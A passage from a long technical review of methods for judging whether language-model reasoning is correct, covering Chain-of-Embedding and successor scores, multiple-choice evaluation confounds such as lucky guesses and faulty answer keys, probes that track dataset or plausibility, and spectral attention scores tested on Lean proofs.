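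There is some leakage because the same model and datasets appear again in the main test, but the labels determined only two yes-or-no choices. The direction was already fixed for the other six models. Wang and colleagues were also stricter than Burns and colleagues, who reported the better of the two directions for every CCS probe. When a CoE score points the wrong way, Wang and colleagues report the resulting AUROC below 0.5.

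In mathematics on Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.38. Distances alone scored 0.75 on the same answers, so the angles probably reversed the ranking. CoE-C scored 0.77, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it is the more robust of the two. But *CoT-Kinetics* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later reported a higher AUROC for CoE-R (0.62) than for CoE-C (0.36) on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

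A user without labels would have had trouble noticing either reversal. Comparing the two formulas' rankings would have given a useful warning on Qwen1.5-7B, where they would have differed a lot, but the user still wouldn't have known which formula to believe. Comparing CoE with entropy, which scored 0.72 there, would also have helped, but a user who trusted entropy enough to overrule CoE could have just used entropy.

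One remedy is for the user to check some answers by hand. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a value of 0.38 would be two standard deviations below 0.5. Checking about a hundred answers would therefore usually reveal a reversal of this size. However, the user would need to label a new set for each model and type of task, and the method was meant to work without labels.

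Another option is to derive the direction from theory. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, did this for a score based on attention instead of movement between layers. They argued that further training would hardly change the pattern when a model attends sharply to a few tokens, whereas diffuse attention suggests that the answer has less support in the training data and should therefore predict errors. They checked part of the argument on successive versions of a small model, using reference answers but without grading the model's own answers. With its direction fixed this way, the score averaged 0.74 over five models and five datasets, compared with 0.49 for a training-free score based on changes in hidden states.

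### Retests and successors

Other groups have mostly found lower figures for CoE than Wang and colleagues did. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two models and four multiple-choice datasets and found AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues had also tested one of the models, Llama3-8B, so the results can be roughly compared. They reported 0.62 for CoE-C on MMLU and 0.58 on Belebele, while *STEP* reports 0.54 and 0.53. Different prompts and samples may explain some of the gap.

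The closest successor is CoT-Kinetics, by Bi and colleagues. It averages hidden states over the reasoning trace, leaving out the final answer. It then adds up the length of each move between layers and how much each move differs from the previous one, and subtracts a multiple of the entropy. On GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it scored 0.76, against 0.71 for CoE-R and 0.68 for entropy. On MMLU, it beat entropy by only 0.01 to 0.02 across four models, and entropy alone beat both CoE scores on all four.

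Bi and colleagues present their score as a measure of how sound the reasoning is, even when a poor trace leads to a correct answer. They grade every trace by its final answer, so their experiments can't support this claim. If the score worked as they intend, giving a low value to a correct answer with bad reasoning would lower its AUROC.

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods on four models and six datasets. Averaged over the 24 combinations, CoE scored 0.61 and CoT-Kinetics 0.57. CoE scored below 0.5 in two combinations and CoT-Kinetics in six, so the successor seems to have the direction problem at least as badly. The paper's own method did better, at 0.62 to 0.87, but it needs labels. It uses correct and incorrect traces to choose which directions in the hidden states to measure, then fits a classifier to those measurements.

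The strongest training-free results from hidden-state paths come from following the states along the trace instead of up through the layers. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens, average the hidden states within each block and track how the average moves from block to block. They compute three signals at each layer and average them over the layers:

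- Net change is the distance from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks.
- Cumulative change is the total distance travelled from block to block.
- Aligned change measures how closely each move points in the overall direction of travel.

The tests covered three reasoning models on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning puzzles. Cumulative change did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.74 and a range of 0.66 to 0.95. Aligned change averaged 0.73 and net change 0.71. Versions of CoE's distance and angle averaged 0.58 and 0.67 on the same traces and were much less stable. On the competition problems, the distance measure scored 0.80 with one model and 0.30 with another.

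Correct answers tended to have less cumulative change, so Vilas and colleagues reversed this signal's sign to make it comparable with the others. The reversed signal was above 0.5 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, a better record than CoE's. Wang and colleagues interpret a winding path as deliberation, while Vilas and colleagues interpret it as wandering. Both could be right, since Wang's path runs through layers and Vilas's runs through text. But either interpretation would have sounded plausible before anyone looked at the labels, so intuition is a poor guide to whether more or less movement goes with correct answers.

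Trace length offers another, simpler explanation for these results. Cumulative change is a sum over blocks, so it tends to grow with trace length, while net change is divided by the number of blocks, so it tends to shrink. Models tend to write longer traces for harder problems and to get more of those problems wrong. Vilas and colleagues tested length by picking the shortest of five answers to each problem, which was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote. But this test only compares answers to the same problem, while their AUROCs also compare answers to different problems, where length is likely to be more informative. They give no AUROC for length alone, and I expect this baseline would account for a good part of the 0.74.

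A method that ignores hidden states has done better still on multiple-choice questions. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each step, add the words "Final Answer:" and record the probability the model gives to the option it eventually chose. The plain average of these probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.92 on the datasets where CoE scored 0.51 to 0.65. This average measures how early and how firmly the model settled on its answer, so a model that settled early on the right option and then wrote an invalid argument for it would get a high score.

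### From whole answers to single steps

None of these tests shows whether a score can find a faulty step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested CoE on this task as a baseline for its own method, which trains on step labels. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve logical expressions, arithmetic problems and GSM8K questions, and applied each score to one step at a time. A program checked the logic and arithmetic steps. A stronger language model judged the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

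The table gives AUROCs for detecting incorrect steps. "Energy" is a score computed from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. The last column gives results for a linear probe trained on labeled data, using the average hidden state of each step.

| Task | CoE-R | CoE-C | Energy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
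| GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On GSM8K, both CoE scores were close to chance. The figures for logical expressions are less reliable because only 0.2% of those steps were wrong. CoE-C did better than chance on arithmetic, at 0.69, but energy did better still without using hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues point out that CoE was designed for complete traces, and there are good reasons to expect it to do worse on steps. One reason is that it averages over tokens, and a step has fewer tokens than a full answer. If an answer has 400 tokens and a step has 20, random variation between tokens affects the step's average about 4.5 times as much (the square root of 20), so the particular words in the step may hide any difference due to correctness. The trained probe used the same kind of average and also did badly, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the averaging and not only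 in CoE's formula.

Another reason is that a score for whole answers can reflect the difficulty of the question, which is the same for every step of a trace. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, suppose each answer has five steps and each wrong answer contains one faulty step. The score that depends only on difficulty would still reach 0.68 when all the steps are pooled, because most faulty steps come from hard questions. It would reach exactly 0.5 when comparing steps within the same trace. A user who wants to find the mistake in a trace needs the within-trace comparison, so a test of a step detector should report it separately.

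The arithmetic result could have a similar explanation for individual steps. Models make more mistakes on harder sums, and harder sums may move the hidden states differently whether or not the model gets them right. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same sum would show whether CoE-C detects errors or only difficulty.

Even then, the score might not detect local validity. In the pen trace, the valid step "So the boxes hold 38 pens" only repeats an earlier result. If that result had been the correct 36, the model would do much the same work to repeat it, so CoE might well give the two versions similar scores, as a validity detector should. But the scores could be similar only because both versions are easy to write, and an invalid step that is just as easy to write could then get the same score.

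## What multiple-choice questions can show about reasoning

Half of the datasets Wang and colleagues used to test Chain-of-Embedding are multiple-choice, as are all four in Yu and colleagues' retest. Researchers like the format because it is easy to grade. Each question has one right letter, so a program can mark thousands of answers by comparing letters, whereas a correct free-form answer can be written in many ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with marking by human experts, which is too slow and costly for most evaluations. Exams and textbooks also supply plenty of multiple-choice questions.

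A model can pick the right letter after bad reasoning or the wrong letter after good reasoning. If this happens often, even a perfect detector of valid reasoning will get a mediocre score.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. Assume that it reasons validly on a fraction v of the questions and guesses on the rest, that valid reasoning always leads to the right option, that a guess is equally likely to land on any option, and that the answer key has no mistakes. Then

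v + (1 − v)/4 = 0.6

which gives v = 0.467. The model guesses on the other 53.3% of questions and gets a quarter of those right, or 13.3% of the total. Lucky guesses therefore make up 0.133/0.6, or 22%, of its correct answers.

A perfect detector of valid reasoning would give 1 to every validly reasoned answer and 0 to every guess. To find its AUROC for final-answer correctness, pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. The wrong answer is always a guess, so it scores 0. The correct answer scores 1 in 77.8% of cases. In the other 22.2% both score 0, and a tie counts as half:

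AUROC = 0.778 + 0.222/2 = 0.89

Under these assumptions, a detector could score higher only by telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which has nothing to do with valid reasoning. The ceiling depends on the model's accuracy and would be 0.98 for a model that is right 90% of the time.

The assumption about guesses is the most doubtful, because models can often do better than chance without seeing the question. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, hid the questions from three small models, which still averaged 40.5% on the science questions of ARC and 32.5% on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options alone, and it reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so 41% is about four times the chance rate. The table shows how better guessing affects the example if the model's accuracy stays at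 60%.

| Chance that a guess is right | Questions reasoned validly | Correct answers that are guesses | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 22% | 0.89 |
| 39% | 34% | 43% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 20% | 67% | 0.67 |

The case in the last row is plausible. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. The paper also found that such success often takes some skill. In many traces, the model tried to infer the missing question. When it did this and chose the right option, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Calling all of this "guessing" is therefore too crude, and it is unclear what score a validity detector should give a model that rules out two options for good reasons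 and then picks one of the others.

A model can also reason correctly and still choose the wrong option. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, put 300 grade-school mathematics problems into several formats and graded the models' reasoning by hand. With five options, Llama3 8B reasoned correctly on 81.0% of the problems but chose the right option on only 66.7%. This was partly because the right option was "Something else" for a fifth of the problems, and some models kept recalculating instead of choosing it. With true-or-false questions, Gemma 7B answered "true" almost regardless of its reasoning. When "true" was right, it answered correctly on 98.3% of the problems and reasoned correctly on 57.0%. When "false" was right, it answered correctly on 10.0% and reasoned correctly on 45.7%.

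Removing the options makes lucky answers rarer, but a correct answer can still follow a faulty step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models on physics questions that require an exact answer, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 154 traces with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error, but the argument for the answer depended on the error in only two. In the other 22, the model abandoned or repaired the faulty line, or the mistake did not affect the conclusion. For strong models on questions that are hard to guess, a correct answer seems to be decent evidence that the main argument holds, but weaker evidence that every step is correct.

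### Wrong answer keys

The calculation also assumed a perfect answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of all the benchmark's questions are faulty. Some are unclear, some have several right options or none, and some have the wrong option marked as correct. Faults are more common in certain subjects, and the experts found them in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Formal logic, probably the subject closest to a test of validity, has a fault rate above 10%. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent.

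*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a third kind of fault, in which the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its format. Questions that aren't multiple choice can also have wrong answer keys. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 exact-answer questions and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical for 16 of them.

Guesses are the larger problem when testing detectors on weak models, but wrong answer keys become the larger problem as models improve. If 3% of keys are wrong, which is about half of the estimated fault rate for MMLU, the AUROC of a perfect detector falls only from 0.89 to 0.87 for the model with 60% accuracy. For a model that reasons validly on 95% of questions and guesses evenly on the rest, unlucky guesses make up 3.75% of all questions, and valid answers to questions with wrong keys make up 2.85%. So 43% of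 the answers marked wrong are validly reasoned, and the AUROC of a perfect detector falls from 0.99 to 0.78.

A strong model might instead have seen the questions in training and memorised the wrong answers in the key. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A memorised answer is then marked correct, although no valid reasoning could have produced it.

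### A probe that recognised the dataset

Guesses and wrong answer keys mostly lower a good detector's score, but combining several multiple-choice datasets can give a perfect score to a probe that has only learned to tell the datasets apart. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, differ across three kinds of reasoning. They took the 250 questions for each kind from a different dataset.

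| Dataset | Kind of reasoning | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive: applying rules to reach a conclusion that must follow | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive: generalising from observed patterns | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive: choosing the best explanation of two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

A linear probe trained to predict the kind of reasoning from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt was right on 100% of the held-out questions at layer 32. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe trained to predict the dataset had the same labels under different names and necessarily scored 100% too. The model had also not yet written any reasoning at that token, so the first probe most likely relied on the wording and layout of the prompts. The number of answer options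 was not the only clue, because a probe trained on just the two datasets with four options was still nearly perfect.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format by residualising the hidden states. They predicted each entry of a hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, and kept only the prediction error. Removing the dataset amounts to subtracting each dataset's mean, as CCS does with the "Yes" and "No" texts, so only the variation within each dataset remains. A probe trained on these residuals was right about 33.5% of the time, where chance is 33.3%.

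This test can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, so subtracting each dataset's mean also removes every average difference between the kinds of reasoning, whatever its cause. A linear probe of this type can barely separate groups whose averages are equal, so its accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent deduction and induction differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

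They also tested whether the difference between the groups affects the model's answers. This test uses steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model writes. The vector pointed from the average hidden state for one kind of reasoning to the average for another, and Sahoo and colleagues counted how many previously wrong answers became right. Any large enough push might change an answer, so they repeated the test with 20 random vectors of the same length. The chosen vector corrected 40.0% of the answers and the random ones 31.7% on average. Five of the random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

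p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286

This result is no evidence that the direction matters, but the test was too small to rule it out. It used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one answer. The multiple-choice format may explain the high figure for random vectors, since a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three options will be right a third of the time.

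The study does establish that the 100% accuracy was not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning. Detectors of correctness have the same problem, because the model's accuracy differs between the datasets. On these 750 questions, a score based only on the dataset, ranking ARC above αNLI and αNLI above LogiQA, would have an AUROC of 0.69 for final-answer correctness. Computing the AUROC within each dataset would reduce it to 0.5, the chance level.

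### Valid or merely believable

Even within one dataset, a probe may detect whether the conclusion is believable rather than whether the argument is valid. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that models, like people, tend to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. In one of their examples, the premises are that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The conclusion is surely true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students.

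In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the source of this bias in the hidden states. They built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, from ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have a true conclusion and half a false one, and both halves contain valid and invalid arguments. For instance, "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid although its conclusion is false. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy at judging validity without writing out its reasoning.

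| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

On average, the model was 35 percentage points more accurate on valid arguments with true conclusions and invalid arguments with false conclusions than on other arguments. This gap fell to 10 points when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity by taking the model's average hidden state just before a "valid" verdict and subtracting the average just before an "invalid" one. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using a separate task in which the model judged the conclusions on their own as true or false. They grouped the hidden states by the model's verdicts, not by the correct answers, so the directions reflect what the model is about to answer.

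In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The validity direction had similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions from two control tasks, judging whether a request is harmless and judging which of two terms is broader. These tasks also have two possible answers, so that feature alone does not explain the overlap between validity and plausibility. But the model has to accept or reject a statement in the validity and plausibility tasks and not in the controls, so part of the overlap could represent a general readiness to agree.

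The causal test added the plausibility direction while the model judged validity, and vice versa, always pushing against the model's original verdict. At some of the later layers, each direction reversed many of the verdicts on the other task. Across ten models and several prompts, greater similarity between the two directions also went with a stronger bias. But the similarity can't fully explain the bias, because having the model write out its reasoning reduced the bias without noticeably reducing the similarity.

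In a simplified example, the validity and plausibility directions each have length 1, and their similarity is 0.6. Each step's hidden state is the sum of the two directions, with the validity direction negated if the step is invalid and the plausibility direction negated if its conclusion is unbelievable. The researcher builds a detector by subtracting the average hidden state of the invalid training steps from that of the valid ones. If the training data contain all four combinations of validity and believability equally, the detector points along the validity direction. If all the valid steps have believable conclusions and all the invalid steps have unbelievable ones, it points along the sum of the two directions.

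| Step | Score after balanced training | Score after training on believable valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 0.4 | 0 |
| Invalid, believable | −0.4 | 0 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −1.6 | −3.2 |

The detector in the last column separates its own training data perfectly but cannot distinguish the middle two rows. These rows correspond to steps 2 (valid but false) and 3 (true but invalid) of the pen trace. Balanced training helps, but the middle rows are then only 0.8 apart, compared with 3.2 for the outer rows, so noise will more easily cause errors between them. A probe with fitted weights could learn to ignore the plausibility direction, but only if its training data included the middle rows.

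Ordinary multiple-choice sets contain few valid arguments with false premises or conclusions, because the right option is normally true and the reasoning that leads to it normally uses true facts. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data have the same gap, since most valid arguments that people write down have true premises.

### Answers that survive a faulty step

Final-answer labels also don't reveal faulty steps that leave the answer unchanged. To measure how often this happens, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On MMLU, the corruptions included ruling out the right option and confidently asserting a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. BIG-Bench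 Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

When Jia and Mu corrupted reasoning steps on MMLU, Gemma kept the right answer in 78% of cases, Llama in 37% and the DeepSeek model in 97%. If a detector flagged every corrupted step in Gemma's traces, grading it by final answers would count 78% of these correct flags as false alarms. The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret because the corrupted steps came after the model's main reasoning section, and the model may already have settled on the answer in that section.

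These rates depend on what is left in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model was right 98.7% of the time after corrupted reasoning that still ended in the correct answer, but only 35.3% of the time after correct reasoning that ended in a wrong one. A study that leaves the answer in the trace may therefore measure little more than whether the model copies it. Jia and Mu avoided this by deleting the rest of the trace, including the answer.

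How often a model still answers correctly after an inserted error is also a poor estimate of how often final-answer labels miss natural errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. Without inserted mistakes, this happened in less than 2% of cases. That figure counts only reasoning that reached a wrong conclusion. The ProcessBench experts found that faulty steps on the way to a right conclusion are more common.

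### What careful use can establish

Some of these problems are smaller than they look, and researchers can reduce others. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on questions designed to expose this shortcut and found no sign that the models relied on it. The lower rows of the guessing table are therefore probably too pessimistic for most models.

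Researchers can also screen the questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question if models can answer it from the options alone but cannot reconstruct what it asked. It does not flag questions that models answer by inferring what was asked. Chandak and colleagues remove the options and have a second model compare the free-form answer with the reference. On mathematics problems, the second model's grades agreed almost perfectly with those of a rule-based grader (0.97, where 1 is perfect), while multiple-choice grading scored 0.26. A researcher testing a detector could keep only the correct answers that the model also gives without options, which should remove most lucky guesses without anyone labeling the steps.

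Errors in a benchmark's answer key don't affect measurements that don't use the key. *Lie to Me* (2026) makes this point about MMLU. It studies whether models mention a hint that influenced their answer, and that doesn't depend on whether the key is right. The same is true of testing whether a detector's score drops when a researcher inserts a faulty reasoning step.

Multiple-choice sets can also rule out poor detectors. In the original guessing example, a perfect validity detector scores 0.89, so a detector that scores close to 0.5 on the same questions is not detecting valid reasoning well. A high score is harder to interpret, because a detector can also get one by tracking the dataset, the difficulty of the question or the believability of the answer.

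Better-designed questions can distinguish between these explanations. The syllogism test also has two options, but logic determines the right answer, and the truth of the conclusion varies separately from the validity of the argument. On the full set, a detector that tracked only believability would score about 0.5, which might be mistaken for weak detection of validity. On only the valid arguments with false conclusions and the invalid arguments with true conclusions, it would rank every pair in the wrong order and score 0, while a perfect validity detector would score 1.

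## Attention patterns and the validity of formal proofs

The author of a formal proof states the theorem first, so there is no final answer to guess, and the proof counts only if every step follows. People write such proofs in languages like Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests them. Proof checkers are an attractive source of labels because they take little compute and need no expert annotators. An accepted proof is almost certainly valid, but a rejection is harder to interpret because the checker also rejects a proof when it runs out of time or cannot find a library that the proof uses.

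Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, used Lean proofs to test a score computed from a model's attention. The score is computed while the model processes a finished proof, rather than while it generates one. Like the Chain-of-Embedding scores, the method trains no weights. Noël reports accuracies of up to 95.6% and argues that the score is sometimes a better test of validity than Lean.

### Turning attention into a graph

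For each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. Noël averages the heads in a layer to get one table of weights, A, and treats it as a network in which tokens are linked by attention. The link between two tokens has no direction, because its strength is the average of the attention each pays to the other:

W = (A + Aᵀ)/2

Next, we form the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a table with each token's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors of L are patterns of values across the tokens, and each pattern's eigenvalue acts as its frequency. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) explains that the patterns are ordered by how rapidly their values change across the graph. A low-frequency pattern gives similar values to strongly linked tokens.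 Any set of hidden states can be written as a sum of these patterns.

Suppose a text has three tokens. The second puts 0.8 of its attention on the first, the third puts 0.8 on the second, and each puts its remaining 0.2 on itself. This gives two links of strength 0.4, and L has the rows (0.4, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4) and (0, −0.4, 0.4). Each token's attention to itself cancels out.

If each hidden state is a single number, the three tokens might have the values (1, 1, 4) or (1, 4, 1). The energy in a pattern is the square of the dot product of the values and the pattern, divided by the pattern's squared length.

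| Pattern | Frequency | Energy for (1, 1, 4) | Energy for (1, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6 |

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the energy in roughly the upper half of the patterns. If only the last of the three patterns counts as high-frequency, the HFER is 1.5/18 = 0.08 for the first set of values and 6/18 = 0.33 for the second. Both sets contain the same numbers, but in the second set the middle token's value differs from the values of both tokens it is linked to. Real hidden states have many entries, so Noël adds up the energy over all of them.

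Noël expected valid proofs to have a low HFER, with similar hidden states for tokens that attend to each other. The method also computes three other measures. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue (0.4 in the example) and is higher when the graph is better connected. Spectral entropy is higher when the energy is spread over more patterns, and smoothness is higher when linked tokens have similar states.

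Because HFER ignores the direction of attention, the values (4, 1, 1) have the same HFER as (1, 1, 4), even though the odd token comes first instead of last. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove in *Self-Attention as Transport* that no measure of this symmetric kind can distinguish an attention pattern from its reverse. An argument runs from premises to conclusion, so HFER can reflect that direction only if the hidden states do.

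### Human proofs against model proofs

The test set has 454 pairs of theorems and proofs from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems translated into Lean. People wrote all 154 valid proofs, and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so a detector that only recognised human writing would score 100%.

Noël ran the proofs through seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He measured the separation between valid and invalid proofs with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. HFER at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones, a d of 3.00. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this d corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98.

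Authorship probably accounts for part of this, because even simple attention statistics seem to detect it. Three that Noël computed, including how evenly each token spreads its attention, separated the human proofs from the model proofs with a d of 1.36 to 1.76. When models had written both the valid and the invalid proofs, the d was between −0.12 and 0.16. Familiarity might contribute too, since MiniF2F is a public benchmark and the models could have seen some of the human proofs in training.

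The first control compares two groups of 16 model-written proofs. Lean rejected the proofs in one group for technical reasons, but Noël judged them logically correct. The proofs in the other group contain real errors. The Fiedler value at the last layer separated the groups with an effect size of d = 1.30 (p = 0.002), but no other measure reached significance. Noël calls this result suggestive rather than definitive.

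The evidence from this control is probably weaker than that, because the 16 correct proofs came from the "reclaimed" group, which Noël found by looking for rejected proofs that the spectral method had classed as valid. They were therefore likely to resemble valid proofs on at least some spectral measures, whether or not their logic was sound. A fair control would use correct proofs found without the spectral method.

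The second control is better because it keeps most of the human writing in place. Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. On Llama-3.2-1B, HFER at the last layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (|d| = 1.10), and the other measures tested also shifted significantly. The score therefore responds to something other than who wrote the proof.

But the damage raised HFER only to 0.378, about 40% of the way from the average for valid proofs to the average of 0.450 for invalid ones, so a threshold halfway between the two averages would pass the typical damaged proof. Spectral entropy at the last layer moved about half of the way. The rest of the gap could be due to authorship, or the models' own mistakes could be worse than the inserted ones.

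An edit can also disturb a proof's text without making the proof invalid. Deleting a step shortens the proof, and a substituted lemma may look out of place. There is no comparison with harmless edits, such as removing a redundant step or replacing a lemma with an equivalent one. If HFER rose as much after harmless edits, it would be detecting disruption rather than invalidity.

In proof search, Noël reports a 4.4 to 6.6% improvement in the success rate when a model writes 16 candidate proofs and HFER picks which one to submit. Authorship cannot easily explain this improvement, because the same model wrote all the candidates. HFER must be related to something else that makes a proof more likely to succeed, which could be validity but could also be the model's confidence or the length of the proof.

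Noël also reports a causal test on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Switching them off in Llama-3.1-8B raised the Fiedler value in layers 4 to 10, which Noël interprets as a loss of connectivity. But by the paper's definition, a higher Fiedler value means a better-connected graph, and it is supposed to indicate a valid proof. The result therefore seems to be the opposite of what Noël's account predicts. Even if the value had fallen, the test would show only that these heads affect it, not that it measures validity.

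### Length and simpler attention scores

Noël rules out proof length as an explanation because accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was between 91.1% and 97.8% in each of five length bands. But these figures can't rule it out without the share of valid proofs in each band. If 95% of the shortest proofs had the same label, a detector could reach 95% accuracy on them by looking only at length. Length is a serious concern for scores of this type. Dahlem and colleagues found that controlling for it lowered the AUROC of their own spectral measures by up to 0.28 on a related task, detecting false statements.

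The comparison with simpler attention statistics is also uneven. Noël averaged the simpler statistics over all heads and layers, while the d of 3.00 for HFER comes from one of its best layers. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which tests a different attention-based method, computes its simple controls at every layer and gives them to the same classifiers as the main method. If Noël's simpler statistics were tested this way, they might come closer to HFER.

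Another useful baseline would use only the written trace, without the model's activations. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* computes similar graph measures this way, linking sentences by how close they are in meaning. If such a score separated valid from invalid Lean proofs as well as HFER does, there would be little reason to think that the attention patterns contain extra information about validity.

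### Where the labels enter

The plain-language summary of *Geometry of Reason* describes the method as working "without any training or labeled examples". It does work without training, but Noël uses labels to choose the measure, the layer, the direction and the threshold. With five measures and 32 layers, there are 160 combinations to choose from before setting a threshold. The accuracy depends heavily on how the choice is made:

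| Protocol | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Tune the threshold on all the proofs and test on the same proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | 82.8–85.9% |
| Tune on one part of the data and test once on another | 73.6–83.5% |

In nested cross-validation, Noël split the proofs into five parts and tested on each in turn, using only the other four to choose the measure, layer and threshold. The last protocol tests on about 91 proofs, so chance alone could shift each figure by several points.

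Thresholds also do not transfer between models. Those tuned on Llama-3.1-8B gave accuracies of 48.9 to 52.4% on three other models, which is worse than calling every proof invalid. Noël estimates that a new model needs only about 50 labelled examples, but a user with none could not set the threshold. Ranking candidate proofs of the same theorem requires no threshold, only the right measure, layer and direction.

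Noël states that each effect has the same direction in all architectures, but in the paper's tables of the strongest results this holds only for HFER, which is always lower for valid proofs. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which applies the same measures to models' mistakes in using software tools, associates high entropy with errors, whereas Noël lists it as a general sign of validity. Dahlem and colleagues saw their signal reverse between two datasets and concluded that such measures need a modest labelled dataset to determine their direction and threshold.

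### Weaker results on informal mathematics

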